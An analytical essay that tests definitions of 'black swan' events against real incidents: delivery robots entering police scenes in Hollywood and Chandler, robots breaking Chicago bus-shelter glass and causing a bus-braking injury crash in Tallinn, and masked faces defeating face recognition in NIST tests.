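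The measure can also miss the rarest events. With the values in the example, crossing is really the better plan whenever the chance of a cordon is below about 1 in 500. If the chance is one in a million, crossing has an expected value of 9.999. A robot with no model of cordons and a robot with an accurate one would both cross, so the gap is zero. If a cordon then appears, the loss is still 1,000 and the developers are still astonished. Aven would readily call this a black swan if the harm were serious enough. Jin and Lee's definition is most useful for risks that are overlooked and frequent enough to change what the machine should do.

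### Five questions for judging a case

Whether an incident with an autonomous system deserves to be called a black swan depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who was surprised? The developers, the operator, the remote supervisor who watches the robot from a distance, and the people on the street all know different things. The date matters too, because an event that surprised everyone in March may be in the test suite by April.

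2. In which way were they surprised? The event may have been an unknown unknown, an unknown known or an event judged negligible. Evidence for this has to come from before the incident, in the form of earlier cases, published warnings or the company's own risk assessments. Statements made afterwards are weak evidence, since a company has an obvious interest in saying that nobody could have known.

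3. How serious was the harm? None of the definitions sets a threshold, and the association was content with one poisoned man. Actual harm should be kept apart from harm that might have happened, because almost any incident becomes a catastrophe if one is free to imagine a worse ending.

4. What combined to produce the event? For an incident to count as emergent, it has to come from an interaction, as at Deepwater Horizon, where the failures mattered together.

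5. What was the right action? Risk researchers have no need of this question, since a storm or a virus does not make decisions. It comes from the 2024 definition, which expects the machine to decide correctly. A fair answer considers what the system's sensors could have detected at that moment and which actions were open to it, including stopping and calling for help.

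## The delivery robot that crossed a police cordon in Los Angeles, 2022

Al-Shareefy and colleagues introduce their idea with a crime-scene incident that took place outside Hollywood High School on Tuesday, 13 September 2022. Just before 9:45 a.m., police received a report of shots fired in a classroom, according to FOX 11's *Lockdown lifted at Hollywood High School*. ABC7's *Active shooter report at Hollywood High School deemed a 'hoax,' authorities say* (2022) adds that the caller spoke of six victims. The school went into lockdown, at least 20 patrol cars arrived, and officers closed nearby streets and ran yellow tape across the pavement.

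At about 10 a.m., a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove up to the tape. William Gude, who runs the Twitter account Film the Police LA, was there to record the police and also filmed the robot. A cameraman lifted the tape and the robot went under it. According to Government Technology, it then crossed the street and stopped briefly before finding a way through the officers and civilians on the other side. The officers were busy directing a crowd that included parents with children.

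Accounts differ on what the robot did before someone lifted the tape. Hope (2022) writes in *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* that it waited, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene* also describes a pause. Gude, however, recalls in Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene* that the robot kept trying aggressively to get around the tape. Both descriptions could fit a robot that stops, turns a little and stops again.

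At 10:52 the school superintendent announced that the report was a hoax. Police had searched the campus and found no evidence of a shooting. But the robot had crossed the cordon most of an hour earlier, when the officers there still had to assume that a gunman was in the building.

### An unintended cooperation

Al-Shareefy and colleagues analyse the incident in terms of purposes. In their approach, every system behaves as if it had a primary purpose and takes on auxiliary purposes to achieve it. The robot's purpose was to travel down the street, and the cameraman's was to film. They write that these purposes "somehow cooperated", and the cameraman took on the extra purpose of letting the robot through.

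They also call the incident a "catastrophic failure" because the robot might have tampered with or destroyed evidence. Nobody reported any such damage, and there had been no shooting to leave evidence. The danger looked more real at 10 a.m., although the reported shots were in a classroom and the robot was on the street. A fleeing gunman could have dropped a weapon or left blood on the pavement, and the robot's wheels could have disturbed either. A robot with cameras may also help investigators. 404 Media reports that in 2023 Serve gave the Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots.

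In the video, a bystander asks "what if there's a bomb?", VICE reports. VICE considers the fear reasonable and points to Dallas, where police killed a suspected mass shooter in 2016 with explosives strapped to a robot. An officer at a cordon cannot see inside a closed delivery compartment, so even a robot carrying only food could draw officers away from an emergency, though none of the accounts describes this happening in Los Angeles.

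The robot entered a place where it could have done serious harm, but it did none. "Catastrophic" is too strong a word for possible damage of this kind.

### Serve's version

Serve said a person was to blame. Spokesperson Aduke Thelwell told Gizmodo that the company's standard procedure was to reroute at barrier tape, but the robot's supervisor "believed they were being waved through". Serve's robots drive themselves most of the time, and remote supervisors help them with problems such as blockages. Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'* shows one supervisor steering a robot with a gaming controller while watching several camera feeds. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot would never have crossed on its own, because its systems hold it back until a human gives the go-ahead.

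If this is true, the incident involved a third participant, the supervisor, whom Al-Shareefy and colleagues leave out of their description. The omission matters because they distinguish "control", in which one system directly causes another to act, from "influence", in which it does so indirectly, through something else. They describe the cameraman opening a path and the robot taking it, but in Serve's version the cameraman at most influenced the supervisor, who controlled the robot.

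Serve did not say who appeared to wave the robot through. WTAM's *Food Delivery Robot Rolls Right Through An Active Crime Scene* reports that the supervisor thought it was officers, but the Serve statement it quotes does not mention them. If the supervisor took a cameraman for someone in charge, the mistake was about authority, but if an officer did beckon, there was hardly a mistake at all. An intermediate possibility is that the supervisor misread the officers' inaction, since the robot passed while they looked on, according to the Washington Examiner (2022), and on a video feed their failure to object could have looked like consent.

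Human error is a convenient explanation for Serve, which sells autonomous delivery, because a supervisor's mistake calls for better training, while a software fault could be present in every robot in the fleet. Kashani even argued that the video showed the need to rely more on artificial intelligence, because humans make mistakes. But admitting that an employee broke procedure is unflattering, and Serve does not always blame people. After one of its robots crashed in Chicago in March 2026, Kashani said that three sensors had failed at once, according to GRASP Lab. Gude's video shows the robot only from the outside, so it can't establish whether the supervisor or the software sent the robot across the cordon. The robot's logs could, if they recorded which commands came from the supervisor and when.

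Kashani's claim that the robot would not have crossed alone may be true only because it needed human approval at any intersection, with or without police. In PYMNTS's *Can Delivery Robots Solve Last-Mile Logistics Issues?*, he explains that Serve uses people to make sure its robots cross intersections safely. The tape in Hollywood was at a street corner, and the robot crossed the road straight after passing it. If it was waiting for that routine approval, his claim does not show whether the software had recognised the tape. A supervisor's approval that normally means "no cars are coming" would also have let the robot into a police scene.

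Gude's recollection is harder to reconcile with the company's account. If the robot was repeatedly trying to get around the tape, either the software or the supervisor was departing from the procedure before the cameraman did anything. But a robot looking for another route might move similarly, and a witness on the pavement would have trouble telling the difference.

### Why police tape is hard for a machine

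Police tape is a weak physical obstacle with a strong social meaning. It is a thin strip of plastic that a child could push through. It works because people know that the police have closed the area and that they need permission to go in. With a wall, a robot that cannot get past usually has no business getting past either, so its software can treat the two questions as one. Tape separates them:

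| Situation | Is the way physically clear? | May the robot enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Tape hangs across the pavement | No | No |
| A cameraman lifts the tape | Yes | No |
| The wind tears the tape down | Yes | No |
| An officer lifts the tape and beckons | Yes | Yes |
| The police have left but forgotten the tape | No | Yes |

A robot that looks only for free space will fail in the second and third situations. A robot with a rule never to pass tape will handle those two correctly if it remembers where the tape was, but it will disobey the officer in the fourth and take a needless detour in the fifth.

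Detecting the tape is probably the easier part. Sensors have trouble picking up a thin strip that flutters in the wind, but developers can photograph a lot of tape and train a model to find it. Working out what it means when somebody moves the tape is much harder. The second and fourth situations may look nearly identical, with a person holding up a yellow strip, and the right action depends on who that person is. A uniform helps, but private guards also wear uniforms, and a detective may not. In Hollywood, the tape might also belong to a film crew.

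People find police cordons easy to interpret partly because they can ask an officer when they are unsure. Serve's robot had a human supervisor to provide this kind of judgment, but according to Serve, the supervisor got it wrong. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to learned software. Someone familiar with police tape can also misread it through a robot's cameras, with a narrower view of the street and no easy way to ask the person holding the tape.

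### The five questions applied to Hollywood

The incident surprised Gude, who told Gizmodo that he couldn't believe what he was seeing. It is less clear whether it surprised Serve's designers. If the company had a procedure for barrier tape, somebody there had thought about barriers. The only evidence for the procedure is a statement Serve made after the incident, but it is fairly believable, because by making it Serve gave up the excuse that nobody could have expected tape. The designers may not have foreseen that a helpful stranger would lift the tape, and Serve has not said whether anyone had considered this.

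In Aven's terms, this was probably an unknown known, an event the designers did not foresee but others could have told them about. It was not an unknown unknown, because people hold doors open for strangers every day, and Marron and colleagues noted in 2020 that developers sometimes count on such kindness. The cameraman gave the robot this kind of help in a place where it should not have had any. If Serve had discussed bystanders and dismissed them, the event would instead be one judged negligible, but there is no public sign of that.

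The incident caused too little harm to be a black swan. It did little more than embarrass Serve, whose robot appeared in a video viewed more than 670,000 times.

The incident clearly passes the test for emergence, because it depended on several mostly ordinary events coinciding. A hoax call brought police to the school, and their tape happened to cross a robot's route at a corner. A cameraman lifted the tape to help the robot through, a supervisor misunderstood the scene, and the officers let the robot pass. If the cameraman had not lifted the tape, the supervisor would presumably have followed procedure and rerouted the robot, and a more suspicious supervisor would have kept it from crossing even with the tape raised.

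The right action was to reroute or to stay outside the tape until an officer gave clear permission. Both were possible, and the tape was in plain view before anyone lifted it. Accounts differ on who made the mistake. If Serve's is right, the robot correctly stopped and left the decision to a person, who made the wrong one.

The 2024 definition covers situations where an autonomous system has to make the right decision, but on Serve's account, the delivery robot that illustrates it was following a human's decision. The case still fits if "the system" means the robot and its supervisor together. That seems reasonable, since Serve runs them as a single service and the police have the same problem whether the robot or the supervisor made the mistake. But designers who read the case as a failure of machine judgment would tend to improve the software, when it may have been more urgent to give supervisors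 clearer instructions about who can open a cordon.

### The changes Serve considered

Hope reports that after the incident Serve was considering routing its robots away from crime scenes, improving communication between robots and law enforcement, or developing software that recognises police officers and alerts the supervisor.

Keeping robots away from crime scenes would remove the problem of interpreting tape, but someone would have to tell the company where the scenes are. In Hollywood, the robot arrived about 15 minutes after the first call to the police, so Serve would have had to be notified very quickly. Software that recognises officers would help if the supervisor had failed to notice the police, but less so if the supervisor had seen them and thought they approved. An alert from the software might even have strengthened that impression by confirming that officers were present and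 not objecting.

Better communication would most directly address the mistake that Serve described. A supervisor who could speak to an officer, through the robot or by telephone, could ask whether the robot was allowed through. However, this would take up an officer's time during an emergency, and a robot that turned back at the tape would not need to ask.

### Later robots at police scenes

Two incidents in 2026 show that a rule about tape covers only part of the problem. *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* (Landymore, 2026) describes another of Gude's videos, posted on 23 April and also filmed in Hollywood. About half a dozen police officers, firefighters and paramedics were attending to a man in distress on the pavement when two delivery robots, apparently Serve's, met beside them and stopped. One backed away after half a minute. The other stayed less than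 a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the responders wheeled the man away on a stretcher.

Landymore mentions no tape, but a pedestrian would have understood from the uniforms and the man's condition to keep clear. The robots may have stopped because people were in the way, which is sensible in most situations, but here it left one robot standing next to a medical emergency. Serve's idea of software that recognises police officers seems better suited to this scene than to the one in 2022, since a supervisor who received an alert could have backed the robot out.

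The second incident happened in Chandler, Arizona, in June. A DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into a police operation while officers were investigating a possible weapons incident. Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, gives the date as 15 June, whereas KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), published on 24 June, says it happened "this week". Officers repeatedly ordered the robot to turn around, but it did not leave. It was still there when they set off a flash-bang, a device that stuns people with light and noise, at the window of a house. The police eventually had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot by truck.

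KYMA's headline says that the robot disrupted the operation, but Prada writes that it did not directly interfere and that nothing serious came of it. DoorDash said that the robot had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting while the police worked, but Prada describes the video as also showing it trying to drive through the secured area. Like Serve, DoorDash has an interest in a favourable account. Serve said that its design was sound and that a person had departed from it, while DoorDash said that nothing had gone wrong.

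Neither incident was close to a black swan, because no serious harm followed and police scenes were already a known possibility. The Hollywood video had by then been public for more than three years, so any company putting robots on American pavements could have added a police scene to its tests. Stopping may not have been the right action in Chandler. It is a good response for a robot still outside a cordon. Once a robot is inside, stopping prevents a collision but leaves the robot where the police do not want it, and the officers had asked for something else. To obey them, the robot would have needed either software that understands a shouted order or a remote supervisor who could hear the order and drive the robot out.

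## Delivery robot collisions in Chicago and Estonia, 2026

Three delivery robots caused physical damage in 2026, unlike the ones that strayed into police scenes. Two broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago in March. The third ran a red light in Tallinn, Estonia, in October, and the crash that followed injured up to nine passengers on a city bus. The robots had trouble with glass panes and a traffic light, which are ordinary features of a street.

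### Two bus shelters in three days

In the first Chicago crash, a delivery robot hit a CTA bus shelter. It belonged to Serve Robotics, the company whose robot had crossed the police cordon in Hollywood. GRASP Lab places the crash near the corner of Racine and Grand avenues in the West Town neighbourhood on Sunday, 22 March 2026. Popular Science dates it to Monday, 23 March, and describes the robot driving almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering towards it. Surveillance footage in ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026) shows the glass shattering and the robot staying where it was.

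On Tuesday, 24 March, a robot from a competitor, Coco Robotics, broke a glass pane at a bus shelter near Larrabee Street and North Avenue. The shelter had new glass by the next morning, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot smashes into Old Town bus shelter* (2026). The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) notes that neither crash led to any reported injuries.

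The time of day matters because both companies blamed poor visibility. GRASP Lab puts the Serve crash at about 4 p.m. and the Coco crash at about 8:30 a.m. However, according to a local news report quoted in the AI Incident Database, the Coco robot hit the shelter at about 4 p.m., so GRASP Lab may have switched the two times. Either way, both crashes happened in daylight, under cloudy skies, at about 35 °F (2 °C).

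Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see even in the robot's video. He called the design a "Swiss cheese" approach, a term from accident research. Each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Kashani said the other sensors usually catch what one misses.

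The three devices that "failed" may have broken down, or they may have been working normally without detecting the pane. A breakdown of all three in the same second would be either an extraordinary coincidence or the result of a fault in something they share, such as a power supply. Kashani's remark about the video suggests instead that the sensors were working and that clean glass was the common cause of their failure to detect the pane. The crash would then be less of a freak event than he suggested, because the next clean pane could have the same effect. Neither explanation accounts for the turn towards the shelter. The planner may have classified the inside of the shelter as open pavement, but Serve has not said so.

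Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, told GRASP Lab that no sensor had malfunctioned. He said that muted light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. Coco therefore blamed a person, as Serve had done after Hollywood, but this time Serve blamed its sensors.

The operator's mistake shows a limit of remote supervision. A supervisor is supposed to provide an additional safeguard, but one who watches the street through the robot's cameras shares their blind spots. If the glass is invisible in the image, the operator will not see it either. The operator could still have used the knowledge that bus shelters have walls.

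### Why clean glass is hard to detect

Coco's robots use laser sensors and cameras, and Serve's use cameras and several other sensors. A laser sensor sends out a short pulse of light, usually infrared, and measures the time t until an echo returns. The distance to the object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 20 nanoseconds means the object is three metres away.

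This works well for a brick wall, because a rough surface scatters light in all directions and some of it always comes back. Glass scatters very little. When light meets a pane head-on, each surface reflects ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of it, where n is the refractive index. For ordinary glass, n is about 1.5, so each surface reflects (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, or 4%. The two surfaces together reflect about 8%, and most of the rest passes through.

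The reflected 8% bounces off the pane as it would off a mirror, so it returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the pane almost at a right angle. When a robot drives alongside a shelter, most of its pulses hit the glass obliquely and reflect away from the sensor. The light that passes through scatters off a bench or wall behind the pane and returns. The sensor then correctly detects a wall five metres away, and the software marks the space in front of the wall as free. Sometimes the reflected light hits another object and comes back by the same path, and the sensor registers an object behind the pane that isn't there.

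Cameras have a similar problem. Most of the light reaching the lens comes from behind the glass, so a learned model correctly labels the pavement, bench and parked cars there. A pair of cameras can estimate distance from how far a point shifts between the two images, but the points they match are also in the background. The only signs of the pane are its frame, any stickers or dirt on it, and faint reflections, which may be even fainter under a dull sky.

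Dirt scatters light, so a robot can detect a dirty glass shelter more easily than a clean one. Vijay Kumar, the engineering dean at the University of Pennsylvania, told GRASP Lab that shelters collect dirt and snow in winter and that a rainstorm can make the glass transparent again. Late March is a plausible time for a robot to miss glass that rain has just cleaned. Serve had launched in Chicago the previous September, so its fleet was in its first spring there. But the fleet had also passed shelters for weeks in autumn, before any snow, so the season can be only part of the explanation.

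GRASP Lab says a 2025 study by engineers at the university offers possible solutions, including better internal sensors and ways to deal with the illusion that makes clean glass harder to see than dirty glass. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on two devices. One is a visual sensor that helps a robot judge the distance and angle of mirror-like surfaces. The other uses ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear. Like a laser sensor, it measures distance by timing a reflection, but even clean glass reflects nearly all the sound that reaches it from the air.

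Hopkins concedes that the ultrasonic sensor produces only a "low-density depth profile", meaning few distance readings, so it can detect an obstacle without showing its shape. Smooth glass also reflects sound the way a mirror reflects light, so the echo should be strongest when the sensor faces the pane and weaker when the robot passes alongside. GRASP Lab gives no detection rates for either device. The ultrasonic sensor relies on a valid physical principle, but how reliably it would work on a busy pavement is an open question.

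A robot can also avoid a shelter without detecting the glass, because shelters don't move and a company can map them. After the crash, Serve changed its software so that robots slow down near bus shelters. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, which may be enough to keep the pane from breaking. Coco reminded its operators never to drive through a shelter, "regardless of perceived visibility". Both measures rely on knowledge about shelters rather than on what the cameras show, so neither helps with glass that is missing from the map and that no rule covers, such as an open shop door.

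### Whether glass was an unknown known

Kashani said the crash had "surprised and disappointed" him, but it is unlikely to have surprised roboticists. Engineers had been studying the safety of delivery robots before March, and the Pennsylvania study was from the previous year, so the crash was not an unknown unknown. If Serve's developers had left glass out of their risk assessment, the crash was an unknown known for them, and talking to Kumar's laboratory would have filled that gap.

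It seems more likely that Serve had judged such a collision negligible. Engineers who fit robots with lasers and cameras presumably know that light passes through glass. Kashani's description of overlapping sensors also suggests that Serve had planned for one sensor to miss an obstacle and relied on the others to catch it. A miss by all three would then have seemed too unlikely to matter, as long as nobody considered a shared cause such as clean glass. Serve's risk assessment from before March would confirm or refute this. Somebody at Coco also seems to have thought of the danger, because Hansen said the company had "reinforced that protocol", which suggests that a rule against driving through shelters already existed.

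Two such crashes within about two days look like more than chance. The two companies operate about 100 robots in Chicago. If each drives 10 miles a day, for 1,000 miles in total, and one shelter crash happens per million miles, there would be a crash every 1,000 days on average. The chance of another within two days of the first would then be about 1 in 500. A shared cause, such as rain that had washed the winter's dirt off the glass, would make the pair less surprising. However, Coco's crash depended on an operator's decision, and the weather only made a mistake more likely. A viral video of the first crash may also have made people more likely to film and report the second.

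The assumed rate comes from Coco's statement that this was its first incident of the kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. For one crash in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 180,000 miles to one in 40 million. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, since a robot can drive a long way without passing a shelter. The number of shelters passed would be a better measure, and Coco could probably calculate it from its logs.

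The crashes were only weakly emergent. Serve's crash needed little more than a robot and a clean pane, unless the robot veered for an unusual reason. Coco's crash was a better example because it combined dull light, a camera image and an operator's choice of route. Both robots should have stayed on the open pavement outside the shelter, which would have been easy to do.

The harm was two broken panes, which workers can replace overnight. Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far too small for a black swan. Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident who started a petition to pause the city's robot programme until after a public hearing, said these would be "much different stories" if someone had been behind the glass. People sit and wait in shelters, so an injury is easy to imagine.

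### The response in Chicago

The city seems to have done little in direct response. Walter Red Burnett, the alderman for the 27th ward, said his office was in contact with Serve and was stressing public safety and "consistent monitoring" (Chicago Sun-Times, 2026). The city's transport department did not reply to 404 Media's questions for *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*.

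Before the crashes, the City Council had approved the pilot programme in 2022, and the city had added a category for complaints about the robots to its 311 service line in December. Alderman Daniel La Spata had refused to let the robots into the First District after a poll of residents in which 83% of respondents strongly disagreed with allowing them. At least 3,600 residents had signed a petition for a ban.

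The programme was still running when GRASP Lab published its account in May, and it will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Kashani argues that the robots make the city safer because each robot trip replaces a car trip. That is reasonable only where a car, rather than a cyclist, would otherwise have made the delivery, and the argument leaves out the danger that the robots add.

### A red light in Tallinn

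At about 6 p.m. on Monday, 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a crossing against a red light at the intersection of Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn. Starship Technologies had developed the robot and operated it for Bolt, a delivery and ride-hailing company. The driver of an oncoming city bus braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports this sequence of events, citing the public broadcaster ERR, which got it from the municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport.

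The braking did not prevent a collision. Kaper (2026) writes in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that a camera on the bus recorded the impact and the robot being pushed across the road.

Tallinn Transport said "up to nine" people were injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, changed this upper limit to "at least nine". The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, classes the injuries as minor in its entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, which relies only on press reports. Andrei Novikov, a member of Tallinn Transport's management board, said the police would have to establish what happened.

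The transport company and Starship disagree about what the robot did next. Tallinn Transport said the robot left before the police arrived, which may be an offence for a participant in an accident, and Wilkins repeats a report that it carried on with its delivery. Starship replied that its telemetry, the data a robot sends back while driving, showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) reports that Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, put the stay at about 10 minutes. Much of this is compatible, since a robot could wait for 10 minutes and still be gone when the police came. The telemetry could show whether it then resumed its delivery, but the police would have to ask Starship for the data.

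It is also unclear whether a person was supervising the robot as it crossed. Starship advertises its robots as 99% autonomous, and IT之家 mentions the support team only as helping to get the robot off the road after the collision. The case would resemble Coco's if a supervisor had approved the crossing, but if nobody was watching, the software made the decision without human input.

### How a robot can misread a traffic light

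Aaviksoo said the causes included darkness, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's position. He also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship would fix this.

The alignment matters because the perception system has to recognise a lamp's colour and also work out whom the lamp is for. When a pedestrian signal is red, there is often a green one for the traffic a few metres away, and the two may almost overlap in the view of a low camera at the kerb. A robot can then recognise both colours correctly and still cross on the wrong green. A bright advertisement also makes the colour harder to recognise, by reducing the contrast around the lamp or adding coloured light. Starship's statements do not make clear whether the robot misread the colour or followed the wrong signal.

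The light sensor may have been faulty because a part had broken, which would make this partly an ordinary equipment failure that can be fixed by replacing the part and checking the others. But if the sensor was intact and could not cope with the lights at that corner, every Starship robot has the same weakness, and replacing the part will not help. Kashani's description of the Chicago sensors as having "failed" is ambiguous in the same way.

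A misread signal also does not fully explain why the robot drove out in front of a bus. Pedestrians check for traffic even when the light is green, because drivers make mistakes. According to Tallinn Transport, the bus driver and other road users noticed the robot approaching, so the robot should have had some view of the bus too. A check for fast-moving vehicles could have kept it at the kerb even after it misread the signal. Perhaps the same confusion of lights hid the bus, or perhaps the software gave too much weight to the signal it had classified as green.

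Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This was a sensible first step and quick to do, but it removes the danger at only one junction, and many others have illuminated advertisements.

### How a slow robot can hurt people on a bus

Delivery robots are small and slow so that they do little damage when they hit somebody, but this protection has limits. Wilkins mentions a 73-year-old woman in Arizona who is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. In Tallinn, the robot's small size and low speed didn't protect the people who were hurt, because it never touched them.

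A rough calculation with assumed weights and speeds shows why. A 40-kilogram robot driving at 6 km/h has about 56 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²). A 70-kilogram passenger standing on a bus travelling at 40 km/h has about 4,300 joules, almost 80 times as much. When the bus stops suddenly, the passenger keeps moving until a handrail, a seat or the floor absorbs that energy.

People on board would barely have noticed the impact. Hitting a stationary 40-kilogram object and pushing it along slows a 12-tonne bus by about a third of one percent. This supports Tallinn Transport's account that the passengers fell because of the braking.

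How hard can a driver brake before people fall? Someone standing stiffly without holding on starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where g is gravity (9.8 m/s²), h is the height of the body's centre of mass and b is how far the feet extend in front of it. With h = 1 metre and b = 0.15 metres, the limit is about 1.5 m/s². People who hold a rail or take a quick step can withstand more, but emergency braking might reach 6 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a, where a is the deceleration:

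| Braking | Deceleration | Distance to stop from 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle enough for a passenger without a handhold | 1.5 m/s² | 41 metres |
| Emergency | 6 m/s² | 10 metres |

These distances don't include the driver's reaction time, during which the bus travels 11 metres every second. If a robot appears 30 metres ahead, a driver who takes one second to react has 19 metres left. The bus can stop in that distance, but only by braking hard enough to throw people over.

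In hindsight, the passengers might have been better off if the driver had braked gently and hit the robot. Nobody could reasonably expect that of a driver, who has about a second to decide and cannot be sure that the low shape on the crossing isn't a child. Drivers should brake for such shapes, so the robot's operator has to make sure that drivers don't face this choice.

A company that judges safety by counting its robots' collisions would overlook much of this danger. If the bus had stopped a metre short of the robot, there would have been no collision, but the same passengers would probably have fallen. The company would also count this event the same as one in April 2020, when another delivery robot in Tallinn hit the wheel of a bus turning a corner and nobody was hurt, according to Daily Baltic.

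### How surprising and how serious Tallinn was

The circumstances of the crash were mostly ordinary, though Aaviksoo said afterward that "exceptional situations do occur". In Tallinn the sun sets before 5 p.m. by late October, so for months of the year any robot out at six drives in the dark, and illuminated advertisements are common in cities. Starship had also known for years that crossings were difficult. In 2017 its representative Martmaa called intersections the main concern, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks*. The example given then was different from this crash, in that the robot could not detect cars that may legally turn right on red.

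Starship must therefore have known that a robot could cross at the wrong moment, even if nobody there had imagined this advertisement behind this traffic light. In Aven's terms, the crash was most likely an event judged negligible, and it may not even have been very surprising. Starship has made more than 10 million deliveries, according to its website as cited by IT之家. If each involved one traffic light and the robots misread one light in a million, there would already have been about 10 crossings on red, most of them unnoticed because no bus was coming.

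The Estonian case is more clearly emergent than either Chicago crash because the injuries resulted from several conditions occurring together. These were a misread traffic light, a bus close enough that it had to brake hard, a driver who correctly did so, and passengers standing on the bus during evening traffic. Nobody would have been hurt if the crossing had been empty or all the passengers had been seated.

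The robot should have waited at the kerb. If the signal was hard to read, it could have stayed there until it had a clearer view or a supervisor had checked, although the delivery would have been late. After the collision, the choice was harder. Leaving a damaged robot in the road endangers other traffic, but moving it disturbs the scene, and a participant in an accident has legal duties. The robot could have met both concerns by moving to the roadside and staying there until the police came.

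The Tallinn crash was by far the most serious of the three, since up to nine people were hurt there and nobody was hurt in Chicago. It still falls short of a black swan, because the injuries were apparently minor and the danger was familiar. It also could have harmed more people than the Chicago crashes. When a robot makes a bus brake, everyone standing on board is at risk, which can mean dozens of people on a full city bus, whereas a robot that breaks a shelter endangers only the few people behind the pane.

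## Face recognition when people began to wear masks, 2020

Within weeks in 2020, face recognition software in many countries ran into the same difficulty because people had begun to cover their mouths and noses against Covid-19. Al-Shareefy and colleagues mention this example briefly without citing any measurements, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had made very thorough ones.

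An airport gate that opens when a traveller's face matches the passport photo is an autonomous system in a modest sense, since it observes the traveller and opens or stays shut without an officer directing it. Face recognition software on its own is not an autonomous system.

### How software compares two faces

The gate performs one-to-one matching, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person. Unlocking a phone with your face works the same way. The software first finds the face in the new photo. A trained neural network then turns the face into a vector of numbers called a template. The software calculates a similarity score between this template and the stored photo's template, and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold T.

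A common score is the cosine similarity, which *A novel Facial Recognition technique with Focusing on Masked Faces* (2025) uses for masked faces. For two vectors a and b it is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, developers adjust the network until photos of one person give vectors in similar directions and photos of different people do not.

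Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the passport photo gives (2, 1, 2) and a new photo of the same traveller gives (2, 2, 1). Both vectors have length 3, so the score is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89. If the traveller puts on a mask and the second number in the new photo's vector changes from 2 to −2, the score falls to (4 − 2 + 2)/9 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the gate opens for the traveller without the mask but not with it.

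No single number in a real template represents the mouth, and a mask changes many of the numbers. The network still calculates all of them, using blue cloth where it would normally use the nose and lips, while the stored template describes the whole face. Sometimes the software fails to find a face in the picture at all, because it also uses the mouth and nose for that earlier step.

### False non-matches and false matches

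The software can reject the right person, which is a false non-match, or accept the wrong one, which is a false match. The rates depend on the threshold:

- FNMR(T) is the share of same-person pairs that score below T.
- FMR(T) is the share of different-person pairs that score T or more.

Here are the errors for some invented scores, assuming that a mask lowers each same-person score by 0.25:

| Pairs of photos | Scores | Errors at T = 0.5 | Errors at T = 0.65 |
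|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, no mask | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Same person, one photo masked | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Different people, no mask | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more people who should be let in. An operator normally picks one threshold and leaves it there. If masks then lower the scores, false non-matches rise even though the software has not changed.

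### The NIST test of July 2020

NIST had been testing face recognition software for years and already had the algorithms and photos it needed. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, ran 89 algorithms that companies and a few universities had submitted between April 2019 and March 2020. None of the developers had expected a test on masked faces.

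The stored photos were about 1 million good portraits from applications for immigration benefits. The new photos were 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States, often badly lit or taken at an angle. NIST drew masks only on the webcam pictures. A program located 68 points on each face and filled in a solid shape between some of them. The nine mask variants differed in colour (black or light blue), shape (round or as wide as the face) and how much of the nose they covered.

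NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that, on unmasked photos, it wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people. Measuring such a small rate takes many comparisons. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, a set of slides the same team presented that October, lists 3.2 million pairs of the same person and 200 million pairs of different people. At the threshold NIST set, the 200 million pairs would produce about 2,000 false matches.

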